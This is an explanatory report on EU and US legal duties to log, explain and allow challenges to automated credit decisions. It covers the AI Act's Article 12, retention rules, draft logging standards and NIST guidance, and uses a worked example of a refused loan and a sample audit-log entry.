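# Legal demands for traceability, explanation and contestation of AI decisions, and the technical artifacts that could meet them

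## The laws, who they bind, and a refused loan as the test case

Banks, employers and public offices leave many decisions about people partly or wholly to software. Legislators have responded with duties to record these decisions (traceability), explain them (explainability) and let the people affected challenge them (contestability). Lawyers and engineers often call all three "transparency", which causes problems in practice because a log file or mathematical proof that satisfies one duty may be useless for another.

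A small example makes the differences easier to see. A bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 600 + income in thousands − card utilisation in percent + 5 × years of credit history − 10 × recent credit enquiries

Card utilisation is the share of a person's card limit that they have borrowed. A credit enquiry is a lender's check of someone's credit file, usually after an application. One applicant has an income of 40 thousand, utilisation of 80 percent, two years of history and three recent enquiries, so the score is 600 + 40 − 80 + 10 − 30 = 540. The pass mark is 620, so the bank refuses the loan.

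This formula is deliberately easy to follow. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public introduction to the EU's law on artificial intelligence, justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. Here, anyone can find out by working through the formula by hand. Even so, the answer to "why?" depends on who is asking.

The applicant wants to know which of the four facts led to the refusal and whether the bank had them right. Suppose one of the three enquiries belongs to a stranger with a similar name. To discover the mistake, the applicant would need to see the recorded "3" as well as the formula. Correcting it would raise the score to 550, but the bank would still refuse the loan. The bank, which in this example bought the system from a software company, needs an explanation to check whether the system is working and whether its staff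 are using it properly. If a clerk's spreadsheet supplies utilisation as 0.8 instead of 80, the same applicant scores 619.2 and misses approval by less than a point, so the bank needs documentation that specifies the unit.

A regulator will usually ask about everyone who applied rather than about one score of 540. It may ask, for example, whether awarding five points per year of history shuts out young people or recent immigrants, and whether the company ever tested for that. A court hears the case months later and needs evidence of whether the system produced 540 on that day, from those inputs and in that version, and whether the reason in the refusal letter had anything to do with the result. A copy of the formula from a sales brochure is not enough to establish either.

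### Who has to answer

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in every member state and assigns duties by role. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the test case, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had built the system for itself, it would hold both roles, since "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The Act applies to providers anywhere who sell into the Union, and to providers and deployers based outside the Union if someone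 uses the system's output in the Union.

Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission describes four levels of risk, from practices the Act bans to uses it leaves unregulated, and gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of high risk. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, including the evaluation of individuals' creditworthiness under point 5(b), which makes an exception for fraud detection. A provider can sometimes remove an Annex III system from the high-risk class by documenting that it poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does.

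A formula this simple may not count as AI under the Act, whose definition requires a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A points table that a credit manager wrote by hand would very likely fall outside the definition, and one could argue from the Commission's guidelines on it that a simple regression does too. The test case assumes that the company's software learned the weights from past loans and that the system counts as AI. It stands in for the larger models to which the definition plainly applies.

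The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is also binding and has applied since May 2018. Its main duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Processors, who handle data on a controller's behalf, have lighter duties. The bank is a controller. The software company is a processor if it runs the scoring on its own servers for the bank, and may be neither if it only sold a program. The GDPR's special rule on solely automated decisions applies regardless of the technology, so it can cover a handwritten points table as well as a neural network.

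The two European laws apply side by side. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left the GDPR intact apart from two provisions on particular uses of personal data. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR itself, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

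If the same bank were in the United States, two much older statutes would govern the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, bind creditors, broadly anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. They forbid discrimination and treat a refusal like this one as an "adverse action", which entitles the applicant to learn the specific principal reasons for it.

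The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 binds the agencies that compile credit files, the businesses that supply data to them, and the lenders and others who use their reports. Three of the four inputs in the test case (utilisation, length of history and enquiries) would normally come from such a file, and only the income from the application form, so the American bank would have duties under both statutes. Both are binding and apply whether or not a lender uses AI. The software company, as a vendor, would usually have no duties to the applicant under the first statute.

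The fourth text, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that ignores the framework breaks no law, though a customer or insurer can require compliance by contract. The framework is useful here mostly because it defines transparency, explainability and interpretability separately, which the statutes tend not to do.

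### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages, and the EU has since moved the stage that matters most for the loan. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026. According to the text from the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply. The current dates are as follows.

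| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general application date, for everything without a date of its own |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate and child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems marketed before August 2026 |
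| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems, credit scoring included |
| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 contain the classification rules, the technical requirements for high-risk systems (including automatic event logging under Article 12) and the duties of providers and deployers. The postponement, which is sixteen months for credit scoring, does not cover the whole Act. Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and lawyers disagree about when it starts to apply. In December 2026, an applicant in the EU can therefore rely on the GDPR against the bank, but the AI Act's requirements for the scoring system will not apply for another year.

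They may be further away than that. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, the date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If the software company sold its scoring system to any European lender before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling copies of the same design after that date without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by the 2030 deadline, but a private bank's system has no such deadline. Credit models tend to change, though, and lawyers will probably argue over whether refitting the weights to new data is a significant change in design.

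In the recitals, the legislature attributed the delay to late technical standards, common specifications and guidance, and to member states that had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and that the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's extension to August 2025.

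The Commission had wanted to tie the new start date to the readiness of the standards, but the final text sets fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies can plan for a fixed date, but the rules will apply then even if the standards aren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, a way for Brussels to gain time while leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. In the test case, the changes are indeed largely cosmetic, because the amendment changed when a credit-scoring provider must comply far more than what it must do.

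### The standards that exist so far

The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request. For the Act, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which work on AI through a joint committee. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has its reference published in the Official Journal of the EU. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

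The European Commission put this more strongly in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, saying that manufacturers who rely on such standards are "automatically deemed compliant". "Presumed" is the safer word, since an authority can still show that a particular system falls short. Providers can ignore the standards and prove compliance another way, but this is usually more work and less certain.

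So far one standard has this status for the AI Act. EN 18286:2026 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, meaning the company's own procedures for governing, documenting and controlling its AI development. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and a Commission decision in the Official Journal gave it legal effect on 14 October. It changes little for the refused applicant, despite the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". A company can have excellent procedures and still sell a system whose records are too thin to show how it produced a particular score.

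The joint committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The published ones include technical reports on data governance and environmental sustainability and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but none of these carries the presumption. The standard closest to this report's subject is on logging. It is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and in May 2026 it was a draft out for comment among the national standards bodies. In October the European Parliament still counted every harmonised standard for high-risk systems as under development, except the one on quality management.

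A non-governmental organisation complained to the Ombudsman that private bodies were drafting standards with far-reaching effects, and that the Commission had done too little to make the process open and inclusive. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) nevertheless called for more openness. The complaint has some force in the case of the loan, because the Act requires a scoring system to record events but leaves much of the detail of a good record to the committee, where few loan applicants will have a seat.

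If the logging standard is late again, the software company will have to meet the December 2027 deadline by interpreting the Act itself or by following common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where standards are missing.

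## How traceability, explanation and contestation differ

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which inputs, versions, steps and people produced an outcome. For the refused loan, that means showing that a particular version of the formula took in 40, 80, 2 and 3 on a particular day and returned 540. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends the idea back to design choices and the people responsible for them, so a complete trace would also show who approved the formula.

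Explainability is the ability to say how a system works, or why it gave a particular output, in terms a given audience can use. For example, "Your card balance was too high" may be enough for a credit applicant, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants the model's weights.

Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision, have it reviewed, and have it changed if it is wrong. Alfrink and colleagues use the word more broadly, calling AI contestable if people can intervene throughout its life, including during design. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look only for evidence that could overturn one decision. They contrast this with recourse, where a refused applicant accepts the decision as correct and changes something, for example by paying down a credit card, to get a different answer next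 time.

Statutes don't use these words consistently, so it is safer to ask five questions about each duty than to rely on its title. The table gives typical answers for the loan.

| | Traceability | Explanation | Contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | The software company builds the recording; the bank keeps the records | Usually the bank | The bank |
| To whom? | Auditors, regulators, courts | The applicant; separately, the bank's own staff | The applicant |
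| About what? | The system and each run of it | The system, or one output | The decision, including any human part in it |
| When? | Recording at the time, disclosure later | With the refusal or on request | After the refusal, while the bank can still change it |
| What counts as failing? | Nobody can reconstruct a step that mattered | The account is false, or its audience can't use it | Nobody with power to change the decision looks at it again |

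An explanation of a score is easily mistaken for an explanation of the decision based on it. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these systems produce a recommendation that someone can follow or ignore. In the test case, the formula returns 540, but the bank chose 620 as the pass mark. A full account of the 540 would not explain why the bank lends at 620 and not at 530. Article 86 of the AI Act covers both the score and the pass mark, since it concerns the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

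### Four versions of the refused loan

Suppose first that the bank logs the inputs, the version, the score, the time and the clerk's name, but sends the applicant a one-line refusal with no explanation. An auditor can rerun the formula and get 540 again. Because the formula is short, anyone allowed to see it and the log can also work out why the score was 540. If the bank used a large neural network instead, the auditor could still reproduce the 540 but would not learn from that why the network produced it.

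Ojewale and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was running, with which prompt templates and settings, and who had approved them. The bank could have all of these records and still be unable to tell the customer why the chatbot recommended that mortgage.

In another version, the bank explains the refusal but hears no appeals. Its letter truthfully gives card utilisation of 80 percent and three recent enquiries as the main reasons. The applicant paid off the card two months ago, but the card company never reported the payment. With utilisation at 0, the score would be 600 + 40 − 0 + 10 − 30 = 620, which is the pass mark. The applicant can identify the error from the letter but cannot ask the bank to reconsider.

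Even an official format for giving reasons can omit how to appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state their reasons when they restrict content, and the Commission publishes these statements in a database. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) checked the database's format against ten questions and found no place to answer four of them, including how to challenge the decision. However, the Act requires platforms to tell the affected user about redress, so users may well get this information another way.

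Now suppose the bank gives no reasons but lets applicants appeal to a loan officer who can approve the loan. The applicant guesses that income was the problem and sends payslips showing 45 thousand instead of 40, which raises the score to 545. Approval based on a higher income alone would have required 120 thousand, but a single card statement would have won the appeal. The right to appeal still has some value, because a careful officer might check all four inputs against documents and find the mistake unprompted.

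Finally, the bank might give reasons with no record to support them. Its letter gives card utilisation as the reason, but the bank has since overwritten the inputs and refitted the model. The reason may be true, or a clerk may have picked it from a menu. Brandes calls the truth of a record its fidelity, and argues that nobody can establish it from the record alone, because any check that reads only the record gives the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. Establishing fidelity requires outside evidence, such as a second record by a party that the decision-maker doesn't control. The card company's statement could show what the utilisation was, but not that it caused the refusal.

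When American courts review a federal agency's action, they judge it on the grounds the agency gave at the time and treat reasons offered later as suspect. This rule does not cover a private bank's refusal letter. Records may also be unreliable. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al. in which some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

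### Justification and transparency

A complete and truthful explanation can describe a bad decision. Henin and Le Métayer, in *Beyond explainability* (2021), therefore separate explanation from justification. An explanation is descriptive and depends only on the system, while a justification is normative and is meant to convince people that the decision is good by a standard outside the system, such as a law or a policy. Henin and Le Métayer argue that explainability is not enough to make decision systems legitimate, and that justifiability and contestability matter more.

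A credit example from Tajouri and colleagues shows the gap between explaining a decision and justifying it. Their hypothetical model estimates the risk of default by starting from 0.4, adding 0.2 for low income and 0.3 for recent defaults, and subtracting 0.1 for a stable job. The result is 0.8, which is over the lender's limit. The sum explains the refusal, but it doesn't justify counting low income against an applicant or the weight given to it. Similarly, part of the 540 is explained by the ten points earned for two years of credit history. To justify those points, the bank would need evidence that people with longer histories repay more often, and an answer for 20-year-olds, who can't have a long history.

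According to Tajouri and colleagues, EU law mostly does not require justification. They find no explicit requirement for it in the GDPR, and only the related language of accountability in the AI Act. That is a fair reading of those two laws, but EU discrimination law does require justification in some cases. For example, if a lender's neutral-looking rule puts an ethnic minority at a particular disadvantage, the lender must show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

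The distinction applies to human decisions as well as automated ones. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* reports the philosophers Jongepier and Keymolen's "symmetry thesis", which holds that people are owed the same reasons whether a human or an algorithm decided. For example, a credit-scoring rule that gives five points per year of credit history needs the same defence whether a credit manager wrote it or software learned it.

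Tools that justify decisions are hard to build. Henin and Le Métayer designed one, Algocate, which produces evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues object that it needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of how strong each argument is, and few banks could supply either.

Traceability is related to transparency but distinct from it. A bank that publishes its formula on its website is transparent, but if it doesn't record which version scored each applicant, nobody can trace a refusal. If a bank keeps perfect records but shows them only to its supervisor, its decisions are traceable but not transparent. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) treats transparency as one of several means of achieving traceability. It calls for records of how and for what purpose people created the system, as well as a log of its operations, so that a reader can understand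 why the system behaves as it does.

Software engineers already have a definition of traceability that is nearly as ambitious. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a technical report in which traceability includes the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". Such a trace would include the reason the formula deducts ten points per enquiry, but, as the paper notes, the record doesn't show whether that reason is good.

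The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, also separates record-keeping from disclosure. Its new framework for examiners, which covers credit decisions among other uses of AI, puts documentation and auditability under one heading and reporting and transparency under another (OCC, 2026).

### The NIST framework

In NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), transparency covers "what happened" in the system, explainability covers "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why", including what the output means to the person using it. In the loan example, "what happened" is that the system scored the application at 540, and "how" is the formula it used. The "why" is that the applicant fell 80 points short, exactly the number of points the card balance had taken off.

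This "why" puts the output in context but does not justify it. Others also use these terms differently. Tajouri and colleagues describe authors who reserve "interpretability" for an understandable description of a system's internals, which is roughly what NIST calls explainability. A bank that buys an "interpretable" model should check which meaning the contract uses.

Traceability has no such definition. It isn't on the framework's list of characteristics of trustworthy AI, although Ojewale and colleagues describe it as one of the core ones. The list has "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable", along with validity, safety, security, privacy and fairness. The framework covers record-keeping in its subcategories, the detailed outcomes listed under its four functions.

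| Subcategory | What the organisation does | Closest demand |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.8 | Examines and documents risks to do with transparency and accountability | Traceability, loosely |
| Measure 2.9 | Explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context | Explanation |
| Measure 3.3 | Sets up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and builds these into its evaluation metrics | Contestation |
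| Manage 4.1 | Carries out a monitoring plan after launch that includes user input, appeal and override, incident response and change management | Contestation, with some traceability |
| Manage 4.3 | Tells those affected about incidents and errors, and documents how it tracks and recovers from them | Traceability |

These subcategories only partly answer the five questions. Measure 2.9 is meant to inform responsible use and governance, so its natural audience is the bank rather than the applicant. Measure 3.3 and Manage 4.1 both mention appeals but do not specify who hears them, how soon, or whether that person must be able to reverse the result. A bank could open a complaints inbox, count the messages in its quarterly metrics and plausibly say that it follows Measure 3.3. "Override" in Manage 4.1 also differs from the power in Manage 2.4 to switch off a system that is behaving outside its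 intended use. Switching off the scoring system would prevent further bad refusals but would not reverse this applicant's refusal.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312; Phillips et al., 2021), an earlier NIST report, covers explanation in more detail. Its principles are as follows.

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
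- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The report treats the principles as separate properties, so a system can satisfy one and fail another. A refusal letter that gives "insufficient income" as the reason would satisfy the first two principles but arguably fail on accuracy, because income added 40 points to the score and the card balance took off 80. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so a correct explanation of a mistaken refusal would still meet the accuracy principle. Under the knowledge limits principle, the system should decline to score an applicant who has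 just moved to the country and has no credit file, instead of treating the missing history as zero years. None of the four principles gives anyone a right to object to a decision.

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current in December 2026, though a revision is in progress, according to NIST's website. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those removals would not change the definitions above. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework and a concept note for a critical infrastructure version.

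Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework, but some states have written it into legal defences for companies. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, shields a company from liability under that act if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's companion profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, offered a similar defence, but the legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect. Such a defence protects a company against state enforcement, but a lender must still give a refused applicant the reasons required by federal credit law.

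### Does a challenge need an explanation?

People often defend a right to explanation as the thing that makes a right to contest usable. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To contest a decision, a person must give grounds for thinking it wrong.
2. To have such grounds, the person must know why the system produced its output.
3. An explanation of the output supplies that knowledge in a usable form.
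4. So a right to contest needs a right to an explanation.

A legislature can let the applicant contest a refusal without giving grounds, and require the bank to show that the refusal was right. Muralidharan and Savulescu lean this way. They argue that justifiability, meaning an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct, serves contestability better than a view of its inner workings does. Aler Tubella and colleagues (2020) ask what assurances a person needs to contest a black box's decision, and suggest combining ordinary software engineering with explicit rules. Both proposals require more work from the bank than from the applicant. But they work only if the bank takes the review seriously, and a bank that receives no specific complaint can easily confirm its first answer.

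An applicant can have grounds to contest a decision without knowing why it was made. For example, an applicant who sees "utilisation: 80" in the recorded inputs can prove that it should be 0 without knowing how the formula uses it. Running the system again with the right number is enough to show whether the correction changes the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access and recommend that applicants have it for a limited set of inputs.

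They mainly dispute the idea that explanations of outputs give usable grounds for contesting a decision, and they support this with proofs. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with features x repays, and τ the probability above which the bank is willing to lend. A decision is normatively correct if it matches y. It is epistemically correct if the bank approves the loan when p(x) > τ and rejects it otherwise. The bank knows neither y nor p, so it decides using an estimate of p and recorded features that may be wrong.

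The paper then considers three common explanation methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a very similar case that would have received the opposite decision. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same. Each can clash with common sense, for instance if LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan improves the chance of approval. The theorems show that even when common sense is right, the clash proves only that the model is wrong about some case similar to the applicant's.

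Suppose a more complicated model refused our applicant at 80 percent utilisation but would have approved them at 79. If applicants this similar ought to get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong. It could just as well be the approval, in which case the refusal stands.

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can do better. Wrong feature values are the clearest kind. If the bank trusts its model, and the model's output is an approval once the values are corrected, the bank has to approve the loan. Overruling evidence is a fact that wasn't among the model's inputs, such as a large inheritance that would cover the loan. Predictive multiplicity means that models that perform about equally well overall give different predictions for the same applicant, which can happen because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start it.

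To illustrate multiplicity, suppose the company retrains the model 100 times and 30 of the resulting models, all equally good, approve the applicant. A randomly chosen model then has a 30 percent chance of being wrong if the correct answer was to refuse and a 70 percent chance if it was to approve, so the chance of error is at least 30 percent, assuming the recorded facts are right. Multiplicity seems the weakest of the three reasons to reverse a refusal, because it shows that the method is unreliable for this person but 70 of the 100 models still refuse. It is a stronger reason for a human to review the application.

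The argument therefore fails as a claim about strict necessity. An explanation is still useful in practice because it shows the applicant where to look. Anyone can check four inputs, but an applicant faced with several hundred will probably never compare the card balance with a bank statement if they don't know that the balance mattered. Records have a better claim to be necessary because, as Brandes observes, nobody can contest an input or a rule that was never recorded.

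Some applicants will want to challenge the rule itself, for example the five points per year of history. Neither the record nor the attribution of points is enough for that. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that contesting requires transparency about the rationale as well as the system.

Explanation may also be worth having for other reasons. Nannini cites the philosopher Vredenburgh, who holds that people need explanations to represent their own interests and to follow the rules institutions set for them. An applicant who accepts the refusal and doesn't want to appeal may still want an explanation, to learn what to fix before applying again.

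### Earlier attempts to match laws to methods

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2017) was an early and influential attempt to turn what lawyers want from an explanation into requirements engineers could meet. It proposed that an explanation should answer at least one of these questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a given factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases got different decisions or different cases got the same one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought a system could often answer such questions without revealing its inner workings. They also discussed statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees as other routes to accountability.

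*Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning* (Bibal et al., 2021) compares European rules and sorts what they demand into levels. From least to most demanding, these are the main features behind a decision (card utilisation, in the loan example), all the features (the four inputs), how they combined in the case at hand (the sum that gives 540), and the whole model (the formula). The last two are almost the same for a formula this simple, but a neural network's weights could be public and still leave the individual case unexplained. Every level is a kind of explanation, so the scale doesn't cover logs or appeals.

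*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo et al., 2025) compares the legal and technical requirements for explanations, and Sovrano and colleagues have scored individual methods against legal criteria. The laws themselves still give engineers little guidance. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) notes that the AI Act requires users to be able to interpret a system's output but doesn't explain how to achieve this technically. The eight experts interviewed for the paper complained of vagueness and asked for domain-specific rules, which US credit law has had for decades.

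## Event logs and the duty to keep records

Article 12 is the AI Act's main rule on traceability. Its three short paragraphs do not specify what a credit-scoring system's log must contain.

### What Article 12 requires

Paragraph 1, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" for as long as it exists. This is a design requirement, so it falls on the software company. A scoring program would fail it if it relied on the clerk to write down each result or stopped recording after a trial period.

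A system could "technically allow" logging while the bank keeps it switched off. Other articles make that harder to defend, because the bank must follow the system's instructions for use, and those instructions must describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Paragraph 2 concerns which events the system must be able to record. It calls for a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose, and names three uses for the logs:

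- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a "substantial modification" (broadly, a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose)
- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which means learning from systems already in use
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

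In the earlier spreadsheet error, card utilisation arrives as 0.8 instead of 80. A log of inputs would show average utilisation falling a hundredfold overnight, while a log of scores alone would show only a surprising number of approvals, so the inputs are relevant to monitoring. But the three uses do not include handling one person's complaint, and a company could argue that daily averages are enough for all three, even though averages would never reveal that one of this applicant's three enquiries belonged to a stranger.

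Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Credit scoring has no such list, so Article 12 does not expressly require the bank's log to contain the numbers 40, 80, 2 and 3.

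### Who keeps the records, and for how long

The Act sets very different retention periods for documents about the system and logs of its operation. The table compares these periods with the one in Regulation B, the US credit rule.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
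| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | The same |
| Regulation B, section 1002.12(b) | US creditor | The application, the information used to evaluate it, the refusal notice and the reasons | 25 months after the notice, for consumer credit |

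The six-month retention period is a minimum, and other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change it. The Act doesn't say when the period starts, though the natural reading is the day of the recording. Banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires, so the bank may have to keep its logs for much longer than the software company does.

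Each party has to keep only the logs "under its control", so neither the company nor the bank has to hold a complete set when the software runs on the company's servers. The company's log might hold the inputs, the version and the score, while the bank's systems hold the pass mark, the clerk's actions and the letter. The Act requires member states to provide for access to the ten-year documentation if a provider goes bankrupt, but Article 19 has no equivalent for logs.

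Article 21(2) gives authorities access to a provider's logs on a reasoned request, but only to logs under the provider's control. Authorities must treat what they obtain as confidential. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with authorities. None of these articles lets the applicant see the log.

Regulation B requires an American lender to keep the inputs for 25 months. Its official commentary allows a creditor that decides mechanically to keep only the information it entered into the system, which here means the four inputs. For an ordinary application, the commentary doesn't list the scoring model among the things to keep. A European provider, by contrast, must keep the formula for ten years but perhaps the inputs for only six months.

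In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the OCC also asked American banks to document their models in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works. They did not specify how many years banks should keep this documentation. The guidance was not a regulation, and a bank would need to check for later revisions before relying on its wording.

### The unfinished logging standards

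The European Commission gave the standards bodies little direction on logging. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613, has two sentences on the subject, which call for record-keeping specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12". The passage on accuracy, by contrast, defines the term and calls for metrics. M/613 also has general rules, under which standards should include objectively verifiable criteria and test methods where applicable.

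The resulting draft from CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18229-1, is more specific about the purpose of a log. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The refused loan passes both tests even if the card balance was wrong, because the lender used the right version of the formula for its intended purpose.

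Other parts of the draft are more useful to the applicant. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to occur. If the card company normally reports balances every month and one report never arrives, the missing report would be an event, but the provider would still have to decide it was worth logging.

The draft also requires that, where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, logs be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. It counts economic interference with fundamental rights as harm. It is debatable whether a refused loan causes irreversible harm, since the applicant may be able to borrow next year but may have lost the house to another buyer by then. The provider makes this assessment and also pays for the storage.

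National standards bodies received the draft standard for comment on 28 May 2026, and ISS (2026), the Serbian body, listed the next stage for 27 July. The standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, three months after M/613 expires and about six months before the rules for credit scoring begin to apply. The Commission must still review the finished standard.

The draft also relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that, according to ISO/IEC, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Smith (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage in early June. Under M/613, a European standard that depends on another must make this clear and can't claim to cover requirements that the other handles. A company that wants the presumption of conformity for its logs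 may therefore need to follow both standards.

### The log entry for the refused loan

Without a finished standard, the software company could start from the fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose for every event: an identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, the model, the dataset, the deployment, free-form details and two hashes. The entry below fills in the fields that apply and adds the details needed for the loan. It assumes that the bank refused the loan in January 2028 and that the Act's logging rules cover the system.

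| Field | Entry | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | 2 | Whether the sequence has a gap |
| Time | 10 January 2028, 10:32:07 | Which rules were in force |
| System and deployment | Consumer loan scoring, production server | Which installation ran |
| Actor | Clerk 19 | Whom to ask |
| Event type | Application scored | What kind of step this was |
| Model | Version 3.2, with a hash of its file | Whether this was the documented formula |
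| Inputs | Income 40 thousand; utilisation 80 percent; history 2 years; enquiries 3 | Whether the bank had the facts right |
| Sources | Application form; credit file retrieved at 10:31 | Where a wrong fact came from |
| Score | 540 | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
| Pass mark | 620, lending policy of 1 October 2027 | Why 540 led to a refusal |
| Outcome | Refused, no override by staff | Whether a person intervened |
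| Reasons sent | Card utilisation; recent enquiries | Whether the letter fits the score |
| Previous hash, own hash | 665, 275 | Whether anyone changed the entry later |

The sources are easy to leave out, but in a dispute the bank needs them to trace the "3" to a particular copy of the credit file. Without them, it knows only that some system supplied the number.

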